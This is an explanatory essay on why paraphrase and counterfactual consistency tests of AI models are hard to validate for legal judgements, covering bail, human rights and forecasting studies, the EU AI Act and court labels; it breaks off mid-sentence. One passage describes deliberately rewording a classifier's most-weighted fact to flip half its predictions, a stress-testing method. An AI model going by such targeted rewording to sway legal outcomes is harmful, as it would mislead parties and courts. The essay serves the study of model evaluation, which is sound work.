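# Why paraphrase and counterfactual consistency tests are hard to validate for legal and other high-stakes judgements

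## What consistency tests check, and what it takes to validate them

A consistency test checks whether an AI model's answers to related questions fit together. The tester does not need to know the right answer to any of them, so researchers use such tests in fields like law and medicine, where right answers are hard to obtain. Here is an invented dispute in two wordings.

> Dana agreed to mend Lee's roof by 1 May and finished on 9 May. On 4 May rain came through the open section and ruined a carpet. Must Dana pay for the carpet?

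> Lee hired Dana to mend the roof by 1 May. Dana finished eight days late. On 4 May rain came through the open section and ruined a carpet. Must Dana pay for the carpet?

Suppose a model answers no to the first and yes to the second. The two texts seem to tell the same story, so the model may have got one of them wrong, but the two answers alone do not establish that.

In a paraphrase test, the tester rewords the case and expects the same answer. In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one fact and expects the answer either to stay the same or to move only in a stated direction. Changing Lee's name to Maria, for example, should not change the answer. If Dana finishes on 29 May instead of 9 May, the answer may stay the same or move towards making Dana pay, but the longer delay should not free Dana from paying. A flip is a change in the model's decision between two versions of a case.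 Every flip counts against the model in a paraphrase test, but in a test with a stated direction, only a flip in the wrong direction does.

### The rule behind the tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the reasoning in a general form. Call the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their right answers, which nobody may know, $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A consistency rule links a relation P among the inputs to a relation Q among the right answers:

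$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

Suppose P holds but a model $f$ gives answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ that break Q. If all of these answers were right, they would be the $y$'s, which satisfy Q. So at least one answer is wrong, but we can't tell which from this argument alone.

For the roof dispute, P is "same facts, same question" and Q is "same answer". For the longer delay, with 1 for "Dana pays" and 0 for "Dana does not", P is "the second version differs from the first only in a later finishing date" and Q is $y_2 \geq y_1$. Software engineers have long used the same idea, which they call metamorphic testing. A programmer who cannot verify a sine routine digit by digit can still check that it returns the same value for $x$ and for $\pi - x$.

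Consistency tests are attractive in law because the tester needs to know only how the answers should relate. Ten lawyers may split five to five over the carpet and still all accept that, if Dana owes the money under one description of the events, Dana owes it under any other description of the same events. Expert disagreement therefore does not immediately rule out the test. But the tester must still establish the relation, which requires its own ground truth, meaning a standard for judging whether an answer, or a relation between answers, is right. Two versions of a case form a valid pair when their right answers stand in the relation the tester assumes. Most of the work of validating a consistency test is showing that the pairs are valid. The rest is showing that the recorded flips are changes in the model's decisions and not artifacts of the measurement.

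A single violation of the rule on a valid pair proves an error, but a pass proves very little, since a model that answers yes to every question passes every paraphrase test. One remedy is to also test with edits that should change the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library for testing models that grade other models' work, generates both meaning-preserving edits, which should leave the score unchanged, and meaning-changing edits, which should change it.

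### How a flip can fail to be an error

In the first wording of the roof dispute, Dana *agreed* to mend the roof, and in the second, Lee *hired* Dana. Hiring implies payment, whereas Dana may have agreed to do the work as a favour to a neighbour. In English law a promise that gets nothing in return is generally not a contract, so under the first wording the deadline may not bind Dana, and Lee would have to show carelessness instead. A model that answers no to the first wording and yes to the second could be responding correctly to a legal difference that the person who wrote them as equivalents missed.

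Many paraphrases that would be tolerable in ordinary conversation change the meaning of a legal text. Replacing "pushed" with "assaulted" turns a description of a movement, which could have been an accident, self-defence or horseplay, into the legal conclusion that the court is there to reach. Dropping "knowingly" from "knowingly possessed stolen goods" removes the guilty knowledge that the offence requires, though the sentence reads much as before. Changing "may terminate" to "shall terminate" turns a landlord's option into a duty. A person or a language model told to reword a passage for variety could easily make any of these changes.

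Rewording the facts also differs from rewording the argument. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin staged simulated trials in which an AI prosecutor and an AI defender argued real evidence before an AI judge. Legal Futures reported in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that the stronger advocate models won between 58% and 71% of cases on average across 20 systems. Those swings are worrying, but they do not violate the P and Q rule. A judge ought to respond to good argument, so nobody can specify in advance how the two verdicts should relate. Suttle's complaint is that the models respond too much, which is a matter of degree.

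Even a perfectly valid pair can mislead if the model's answers are unstable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text submitted twice can get two different answers. This run-to-run noise can be large. If a model answers yes to the carpet question 70% of the time under either wording, two runs agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so 42% of pairs flip even though the wording has no effect. A tester who saw those flips and reported that the model is sensitive to phrasing would be wrong. The flips still matter, because if the question has a right answer, each one includes a wrong answer, and Fluri and colleagues are right that nobody should trust such a model with anything serious.

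Other flips come from the software that reads the answers. A program that takes the first word of each reply will record "No doubt Dana must pay" as a no. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that reported prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of rigid scoring like this. Its experiments put benchmark questions to models under varied templates, twelve for the multiple-choice sets, and used a language model to judge the replies instead of strict matching. The model's judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators. Still, the paper's conclusion seems too hasty to apply to every use of consistency tests, since it leaves open how consistently the grading model judges.

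The last difficulty is that a legal question may have no single right answer. Fluri and colleagues assume that one exists, even if it is unknown. But some legal questions leave the decision-maker a real choice, such as whether a sentence should be eighteen months or twenty, or which of two adequate homes is better for a child. Legal philosophers also dispute whether hard cases, meaning those on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree, have single right answers. Where there is none, the $y$'s in the rule refer to nothing, and a model that flips may have given two acceptable answers. One can still object that the flip is arbitrary, because what Dana owes should not depend on who typed up the facts, but the tester can no longer count it as an error.

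### JudgeSense: checking the pairs

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to separate these causes, though it comes from outside law. It tested 25 language models that grade text, which the field calls "judges", on 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The models had to say whether a statement was correct, rate a summary's coherence from one to five, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the better of two responses. Each item came with two differently worded instructions. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both asking for a yes or no.

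Their design handles noise by submitting each wording twice. They measure how often a model agrees with itself across the two wordings, and subtract how often it agrees with itself on identical text. Suppose the model gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. Agreement across wordings is $\sum p_k q_k$, agreement on repeats averages $\frac{1}{2}(\sum p_k^2 + \sum q_k^2)$, and the difference comes to

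$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This is zero when wording makes no difference and negative otherwise. The model that says yes 70% of the time under both wordings now scores zero. But if the second wording lowers its rate of yes answers to 50%, a large shift, the score is only −0.04. Because a noisy model can score close to zero even when wording affects its answers substantially, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any result where a model's repeated answers to identical text agree less than 90% of the time.

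In the results they interpret, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for factual correctness, 4.5 for preferences and 3.4 for relevance. They had set two points as the smallest loss that mattered. Once they stopped counting models from the same company as independent evidence, only the coherence and correctness losses were clearly above that threshold. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which gives answers more ways to differ. The loss fell to 7.4 points when they collapsed the ratings to high and low. A legal tester should likewise expect rewording to reduce agreement more on questions about the length of a sentence or the size of an award than on questions about liability.

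Bellibatlu and colleagues relied mostly on a program to check that the paired instructions asked for the same thing. This automatic audit confirmed that both instructions in a pair request the same set of answers, that yes and no mean the same thing in both, that the vocabulary belongs to the task, and that the two are not near-copies. As the researchers point out, these checks do not show that the instructions call for the same judgement. No independent person or model scored the pairs for the 2026 release. Hand-checking records from an earlier version did not match the new items, and the researchers set aside a model-based check because its validators had consulted the code that generated the pairs. They instead provide the full text of all twenty instructions, which make up forty pairs, so that readers can check for themselves.

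Their worry was justified, because the earlier version, which they withdrew, contained an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. It asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. A model that answered both instructions correctly said yes to one and no to the other, and the benchmark recorded a flip. The fault came to light because the apparent flip rate hardly varied among the models, which suggests a defect in the benchmark rather than in the models. It is easy to make the same mistake in a legal test. If Lee brings a claim against Dana, a model that reaches the same judgement each time should give opposite answers to "Is Dana liable?" and "Should the court dismiss Lee's claim?"

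Refusals need the same care. One model refused about a quarter of the relevance items, which came from a medical collection. Bellibatlu and colleagues remove refused items from the comparison and report them separately, because a model that refuses has given no verdict to contradict. They count unreadable replies as disagreement. Criminal files with violent or sexual facts could plausibly trigger refusals too, and a tester who counts those refusals as flips will overstate how often the model changes its decision.

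One careful reader can check JudgeSense's forty pairs of instructions in an afternoon, because the test rewords only the instruction and leaves the item being judged unchanged. A legal paraphrase test usually rewords the facts, and each case has its own legally significant words, such as "agreed" or "hired". If there are a thousand cases, someone who knows the relevant law has to check each one separately.

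### What faulty pairs do to the numbers

Suppose a tester builds 1,000 paraphrase pairs and doesn't notice that 50 of them change the legal meaning of the case. The model correctly changes its judgement on 30 of those 50, but it also changes its judgement on 38 of the 950 valid pairs.

| | Pairs | Flips | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pairs | 950 | 38 | 912 |
| Legal meaning changed | 50 | 30 | 20 |
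| All pairs | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

The tester sees 68 flips and reports a violation rate of 6.8%. Only 38 of those flips (56%) are real violations, and the true rate on valid pairs is 4%. Although just one pair in twenty is faulty, faulty pairs account for nearly half of the reported failures because the model flips on 60% of them.

Worse, the faulty pairs penalise models that respond to legal nuance. A model that ignored every such nuance, but was otherwise identical, would flip on none of the 50 faulty pairs and score 3.8%, which looks much better. A better model, with 9 flips on the valid pairs and 45 on the faulty ones, would score 5.4%, and only one in six of its flips would be a violation. As models improve, a fixed set of faulty pairs accounts for a growing share of the flips the test counts.

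Lawyers could find the 38 real violations by reviewing only the 68 flipped pairs, which is far cheaper than reviewing all 1,000. Fluri and colleagues similarly suggest, for looser rules, that a human check each apparent violation. This review would miss the 20 faulty pairs on which the model gave the same answer twice. If the right answer had changed in those pairs as well, at least one of the model's two answers in each is wrong, yet the test counted the pair as a pass. If the lawyers can say that at most 50 of the 1,000 pairs are faulty, but not which ones, at least 18 of the 68 flips must still be violations.

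What does a flip rate on valid pairs tell us about accuracy? For yes/no questions that have a right answer, there is a simple bound. Take $N$ valid paraphrase pairs, so that there are $2N$ answers, and let $f$ be the share of pairs on which the model flips. On each of these the model said yes once and no once while the right answer stayed the same, so exactly one of the two answers is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of pairs on which the model was wrong both times. The wrong answers number $fN + 2wN$, and dividing by $2N$ gives

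$$\text{error rate} = \frac{f}{2} + w \;\geq\; \frac{f}{2}$$

With $f = 4\%$, at least 2% of the answers are wrong, or 38 out of 1,900. But the same flips are compatible with an error rate as high as 98%, because $w$ can be anything up to $1 - f$. To find where the model's error rate falls in that range, one needs the right answers to some of the cases.

### Courts as a source of right answers

The obvious place to look for them is in court decisions. A trial court hears the evidence, decides what happened and applies the law to it. The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, often a panel of three judges, which largely accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether that court made a legal mistake. It can uphold the judgment, reverse it or send the case back. The rulings of a final court, such as the UK Supreme Court, on questions of law bind the courts below, and in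 many countries the final court chooses which appeals it hears. A split decision is a judgment in which at least one judge on a panel dissents. A court label is the outcome a particular court reached, used as ground truth in a dataset. The label depends on which court's decision the dataset's makers used, because the trial court may order Dana to pay and the appeal court may reverse that order. The two courts may also answer different questions, since an appeal court that upholds a judgment sometimes means only that the trial judge was entitled to reach it.

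### AI in courts, and what the EU AI Act asks of it

Courts are already trying out AI systems. In England and Wales, the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, has announced AI legal assistants for judges of the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. In its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it, and promises "strict safeguards and robust testing". India's government told parliament in July that a legal research assistant for judges was in pilot testing, according to the news agency IANS in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). California judges are also testing an assistant. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that the parties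 will not know whether it is reviewing their case.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than these policies by setting legal requirements. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists software that drafts judgments as high-risk, along with software that analyses the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply. It does not count transcription, anonymisation or the assignment of cases by workload as high-risk. Under *Recital 61* of the Act, a human must make the final decision. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission's broader guidelines on what counts as high-risk appeared as a draft in May 2026 and will not be binding even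 when final.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's closest requirement to consistency testing is in *Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This means keeping performance steady over time, so a system could comply while changing its answer on the same share of reworded cases every month. Another paragraph is more relevant to consistency testing because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from their interaction with people. The article does not mention paraphrase tests or set a tolerable flip rate, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity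 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. For a system that drafts judgments, this presupposes some standard of a correct judgment.

The high-risk rules for court systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council deferred them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, giving the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers and deployers of high-risk systems that are meant for public authorities and already on the market by December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant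 design change makes the duties apply sooner.

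## The first tests on legal judgements: human rights cases and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency tests for AI systems that outperform the people who would have to check them. In 2023 hardly any such systems existed outside board games, so the researchers tested chess engines. They also included forecasting and legal decisions, where right answers are hard to obtain for other reasons. Law suited the tests because people often dispute whether a legal decision is correct, and because some outcomes are never known. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime on release.

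In chess, the rules determine how the two answers should relate. Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights leaves the game unchanged, because only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's orientation. Yet Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board. Anyone who knows the rules can see that at least one of those estimates is badly wrong. To test legal judgements, the researchers needed rules that were nearly as firm.

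### Rewording one fact in a human rights case

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, usually after national courts have heard the dispute. Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier on an existing dataset that lists the facts of each case in numbered paragraphs, along with the court's decision. In the classifier, Legal-BERT, a small language model pre-trained on legal text, converts each fact into numbers, and a further layer weighs the facts and produces a probability that the state violated the Convention. The classifier predicts a violation if this probability is above 50%. Its predictions matched the court's decisions in 81.6% of the test cases.

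GPT-3.5 reworded one fact at a time in 500 of those cases. It was told to keep exactly the same information and the same formal style, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They first chose ten facts at random from each case and used three rewordings of each. They skipped very short facts and the opening fact, which is nearly identical in every case. The classifier was very consistent, and its decision flipped only where the original probability was already close to 50%.

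They then looked inside the classifier to find the fact it weighted most heavily, and reworded that fact instead. This flipped half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" predictions.

Part of this imbalance comes from the classifier's general tendency to predict violations. It caught 93.3% of the violations that the court found, but only 81.4% of its "violation" predictions were right. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that about two thirds of the test cases were violations, and that the classifier wrongly predicted a violation in roughly four out of ten of the others. If the 500 cases resemble the full test set, the classifier originally predicted "no violation" for about 124 of them. About 62 of these predictions flipped to "violation", while about 26 flipped the other way.

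The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of whether the flips did harm. About 82% of the "no violation" predictions matched the court's outcome, so flips could have corrected at most 18% of them. But 50% flipped, so at least 32 of every 50 flips replaced a prediction that matched the court's outcome with one that did not. Most flips therefore did harm, if the court's outcomes are taken as the standard.

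The researchers obtained the 50% figure by deliberately targeting the fact that mattered most to the classifier, so it does not estimate how often ordinary rewording would change a decision. The experiment with random facts is a better guide to that. The targeted result matters more where someone has a reason to search for weak points, as a lawyer drafting a statement of facts for an AI system would.

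### Is every violation a real fault?

Fluri and colleagues say they mainly use rules that always hold, so that "every violation we find is a real 'bug'", and they accept that they miss some faults as a result. But they also admit they may have overlooked some paraphrases that a reader could plausibly take to describe different events.

Some of the researchers' own sample paraphrases change the meaning of the original. One of their human rights cases involves a man who inherited shares of land in "another village", which GPT-3.5 changed to "another town" in one paraphrase. That change is probably harmless, but one in their forecasting experiment is more serious. The original question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and one paraphrase asks about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties can include the wounded, so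 a good forecaster should give the paraphrase a somewhat higher probability. The researchers had filtered these paraphrases by hand, and they published this set to illustrate the test.

Some paraphrases keep the meaning but use unusual wording. GPT-3.5, for example, changed "the first applicant" to "the primary petitioner". A lawyer would understand this, but the human rights court calls the people who bring cases "applicants", and a classifier trained on its documents has probably rarely seen the word "petitioner". If the classifier's prediction changes with the wording, that is still an error, because the right answer hasn't changed. But it may only show that the classifier handles unfamiliar vocabulary badly, and the error might never occur on files written in the court's usual style.

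The number of flips also depends heavily on how many cases sit near the 50% threshold. A rewording that moves the probability from 51% to 49% flips the decision, while one that moves it from 95% to 55% does not, although the change is twenty times as large. Suppose rewording moves every probability by two points, up or down at random. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 2% of the decisions flip. If a third of the cases are spread evenly between 45% and 55%, flips among those cases alone amount to 6.7% of the whole set, although the classifier is no more sensitive to wording. A tester who selects hard cases should expect more flips for this reason alone, at least if the model's probabilities reflect the difficulty.

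A flip from 51% to 49% is a fault if the classifier has to decide the case, because one of its two decisions is wrong and somebody loses as a result. It is hardly a fault if a person reads the output as a probability, because 49% and 51% are nearly the same advice. Anyone who wants to know how strongly wording influences a model should measure the shift in probability and report flips separately.

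### Altering a defendant's criminal record

The bail experiment changes the facts of the case. It uses records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS software had scored for risk of reoffending. For 1,560 of these defendants, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short description with the person's sex, age, current charge, and number of previous convictions and juvenile charges, and asked whether the person should be released on bail.

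The researchers also made ten altered versions of each defendant's record, five better and five worse. They changed one or two items at a time, for example by adding convictions or replacing a misdemeanour (a minor crime) with a felony (a serious one), and kept sex and age the same. The rule is that a worse record should never improve the defendant's chances.

The main text of the paper reports violations for 78 of the 1,560 defendants, or 5%, and describes them as refusals that changed when the record got worse. But the appendix shows that 68 of the 78 involved an undecided answer. Although the instructions required a yes or a no, GPT-3.5 sometimes remained undecided or deferred to the judge, and the researchers counted a move from "no" to "undecided" on a worse record as a violation. Of the other ten, only three went from a refusal to a grant, while seven went from a grant to a refusal,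 presumably on a better record.

The paper's most striking example, a defendant who gets bail only after the researchers add a felony, occurred for about one defendant in 500. It would be clearer to count the "undecided" cases separately, because that answer gives a judge no recommendation, even if it plausibly lies between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues reply that it is unacceptable in any real deployment for even one defendant to be better off with more crimes. A court could fairly set that standard, but here it applies to three defendants, not 78.

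Run-to-run noise could also account for some of the 78. Take a defendant whom the model refuses, with five worse records that could contradict the refusal. If noise produces a stray answer on just 1% of queries, the chance of at least one contradiction is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

which is about the rate that the researchers observed. In their forecasting experiment, they did measure noise. Repeating a question word for word four times produced a large discrepancy in 6% of cases, against about 30% for four different wordings. They report no such control for bail. They do report that violations fell from 78 to 21 when they raised the setting that makes the model's answers more random, which is the opposite of what noise alone should do. But in the forecasting tests they took the median of six answers at the higher setting and of three at the lower one. If they did the same for bail, the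 extra averaging might explain the drop.

### Is a longer record always worse?

The ordering rule needs a legal premise, and Fluri and colleagues chose one about bail. Earlier researchers had asked people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) had already proposed the ordering rule that more felonies should not lower this predicted risk. Fluri's team preferred to ask about bail because they reasoned that, beyond some number of crimes, one more could conceivably lower the true chance of reoffending, whereas granting bail to the worse offender is "definitely unfair and illogical". They found similar inconsistencies when they also tried the older question.

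With this choice, the researchers gave up an answer they could sometimes check in exchange for a relation they could be more certain of. Someone can later look up whether a released person reoffended, but no later event shows whether that person *should* have been released.

According to the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), bail decisions are meant to ensure that defendants return to court and to protect the community from unreasonable danger. A related provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 903.03*, lists both a defendant's convictions and their record of appearing in court. These two records can support different decisions. A man with four convictions may have attended every hearing, while a man facing his first charge has no record of attendance. A judge who worries mainly about non-appearance could reasonably prefer to release the man with convictions. GPT-3.5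 received only the number of convictions, so its answers relied on assumptions about everything else.

This objection makes "always" harder to defend, but the test is still usable. If everything else is the same, including the attendance record, a lawyer is unlikely to present an extra conviction as a reason for release. Replacing the charge is riskier. Murder is plainly worse than petty theft, but a misdemeanour assault on somebody who lives with the defendant may call for more caution than a felony cheque fraud. A tester could avoid this problem by asking criminal lawyers to approve a list of substitutions before running the tests.

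Actual court decisions support the assumed direction on average. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model trained on historical court proceedings. When its developers increased a defendant's number of prior cases and held everything else fixed, the predicted chance of release without payment fell. But an average trend can have exceptions, and a rule about every pair must hold for those too.

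Past outcomes can't show whether denying bail was correct, because nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have appeared in court if released. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Because the defendants who were denied bail were in custody, only 0.01% of them failed to appear. The researchers tried five ways of handling the missing outcomes, from assuming that every detained defendant would have appeared to assuming that none would. The choice of method affected the predictions more than the choice of machine-learning model did.

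In their example, a model trained on the records as they stand may learn that the defendants whom judges considered riskiest are the most likely to appear in court. This mistake would improve the model's score against the recorded outcomes, but an ordering test could expose it, because the predicted chance of appearing would rise as a defendant's record got worse.

For these reasons, a violation of the bail rule is generally better evidence of a fault than a change of answer between paraphrases. One legal premise covers all 15,600 altered records, so lawyers can examine it once and exclude the doubtful kinds of change. In a paraphrase test, they would have to check the wording of every pair. If the model gives probabilities, the tester must also decide how small a change in probability must be to ignore.

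However, the ordering test applies to fewer cases, because it works only where lawyers agree which way a fact should push the answer. The bail descriptions contained a handful of items, mostly numbers, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the violation rate was low because a model can easily apply a simple rule to so few features. A human rights judgment contains dozens of facts, many of which could help either side.

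### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Neither legal experiment shows whether a model with fewer violations gives more correct answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests this on forecasts, which can be checked once the outcome is known. Eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, gave probabilities for 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended and before September 2024.

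The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, the bettor can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the Democrats win and one that pays a dollar if the Republicans win. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar. This measure grows with the size of the contradiction, so it avoids the threshold problem of the human rights experiment, where a tiny shift could count as a complete failure.

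They applied ten checks, which cover paraphrases, opposites, implications, events joined by "and" or "or", and probabilities that depend on another event. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for four of these checks and for the total. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and inaccuracy rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Check | What it requires | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
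|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicts accuracy very well, but the paraphrase and consequence checks, which resemble the legal experiments, do much worse, particularly on the news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The paraphrase check therefore predicted accuracy about as well as the exam results on one set, and less well on the other.

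Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than guessing, and that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase and negation checks even though its answers carry no information. The correlation also compares whole models, so it cannot tell a judge with one case whether a model's answer in that case is wrong.

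They then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program generated related questions, found contradictions between the answers and adjusted the probabilities to remove them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, and setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, though it was exactly right. We can't tell from the contradiction alone which case applies.

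In their experiments with GPT-5.1, one method removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The researchers did better with a second model, which they trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. It reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7%. For law, this suggests that the arguments a model gives for two conflicting answers may help a reader work out which answer to reject.

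Forcing a model to answer paraphrases consistently seems particularly unhelpful. In an experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), reconciling a model's answers to a statement and its negation raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but reconciling its answers to two paraphrases lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The model had been close to chance on those statements, so neither answer contained much information that could improve the other.

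More recent models still give contradictory answers, though how often depends on how the questions are asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks. One was whether they rated Bitcoin no likelier to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models questions about stock returns, with each question in a separate session, and found contradictions in all of them. When they gave the model they studied most closely all 14 questions at once, the contradictions nearly vanished. A legal tester should therefore submit the two versions of a case in separate sessions, because a model that sees both may make its answers match. Contradictions also increased when the user added the irrelevant detail of having had coffee that morning, and they increased far more when the user offered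 an uninformed guess of 70%.

Andrews and Sarkar also found a much closer link between consistency and accuracy. When they ranked the 15 models by consistency and by Brier score, the two rankings correlated at 0.91. But the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, while the least consistent model was about a hundred times as inconsistent as the most consistent one. The stock returns may also have been in some of the models' training data. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

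In medicine, greater consistency can even go with more errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked models to produce something with a stated property, such as a complete explanation, and then to judge whether their own output had it. Models whose judgements matched their output more often also repeated more physician-confirmed mistakes. This held only between models; within one model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict errors on that concept. Their test is not a paraphrase test, and a model that approves whatever it has written will do well on it. Still, the result is a reason not to choose the more consistent of two models without checking its answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the errors that cause this problem as those where a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 repeated samples.

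Even in forecasting, comparing a model's answers with the truth needs care. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome can leak into a test in many ways, so that a model appears to predict what it has in effect already read. The pairs need checking as well. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to screen their related questions, then read 50 approved groups of each type and found no faulty ones. If the true share of faulty groups were $p$, the chance of finding none in 50 would be $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 5.8\%$. They could therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 5.8% of the groups of each type were faulty. Lawyers could audit a sample of legal paraphrases in the same way.

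### Waiting for the ruling

Forecasts of pending cases can be scored against later rulings, much as election forecasts are scored against results, but the score measures how well a model predicts the court. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the trial court will order Dana to pay for Lee's carpet, and the court does so. Over many such cases, one could calculate a Brier score for each model and see whether consistent models do better. But a model could score well by relying on the judge's habits or on the fact that Dana has no lawyer. If an appeal court later reverses the order because the judge misread the contract, the forecast of the trial court's ruling was still right, even though Dana did not owe the money.

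Defining the law as whatever the courts will do would give Lee's solicitor a usable standard, since clients pay to know whether they will win. It would not help the judge, who cannot work out how to rule by consulting a forecast of her own ruling. The forecast may also influence her, and a model whose forecast led her to order payment would then be scored as correct. Fluri and colleagues list predictions that affect their own outcomes among the things their framework cannot yet handle.

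## What a court's answer is worth as a label: the European Court of Human Rights

Fluri and colleagues scored their human rights classifier against outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. The estimate that most of the classifier's flips did harm relies on the same outcomes. The court sometimes decides the same case twice and publishes how its judges voted, so its records are useful for examining how reliable court outcomes are as labels.

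### One case through the tiers

In 2002 Soile Lautsi's two sons attended a state school in Abano Terme, in northern Italy, where every classroom had a crucifix on the wall. The family asked the school's governors to remove the crucifixes, and the governors voted ten to two, with one abstention, to keep them. Lautsi went to the regional administrative court, arguing that the crucifixes breached the secular character of the Italian state and her freedom of religion. That court asked the Constitutional Court for a ruling, but the Constitutional Court declined because the rules on crucifixes were regulations and not statutes. The administrative court dismissed her claim in 2005, and the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, rejected her appeal in 2006.

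Someone who has lost in the national courts can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. Its judges apply only the European Convention on Human Rights, so they may be answering a different question from the one the national courts answered, and they cannot quash a national judgment. A committee of three judges takes cases covered by settled case law and can give judgment only if all three agree. A Chamber of seven takes most of the harder cases and decides by majority. Either side can ask for a rehearing by a Grand Chamber of 17 within three months of a Chamber judgment, but the court grants one only in exceptional cases.

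*Lautsi v. Italy* went straight to a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, where in 2009 all seven judges found that Italy had violated the right of parents to have their children educated in line with their own convictions. Italy asked for a rehearing, and the Grand Chamber reversed the Chamber by fifteen votes to two, as Borelli recounts in *The Decision of the Grand Chamber of the European Court*. Over six years, Lautsi's claim failed twice, succeeded before the Chamber, and failed again before the Grand Chamber.

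No judge sat on both Strasbourg panels, so 24 judges voted in all, nine for a violation and fifteen against. Suppose each of them would have voted the same way on either panel. If the court had drawn seven of the 24 at random, the chance of a unanimous vote for a violation would have been
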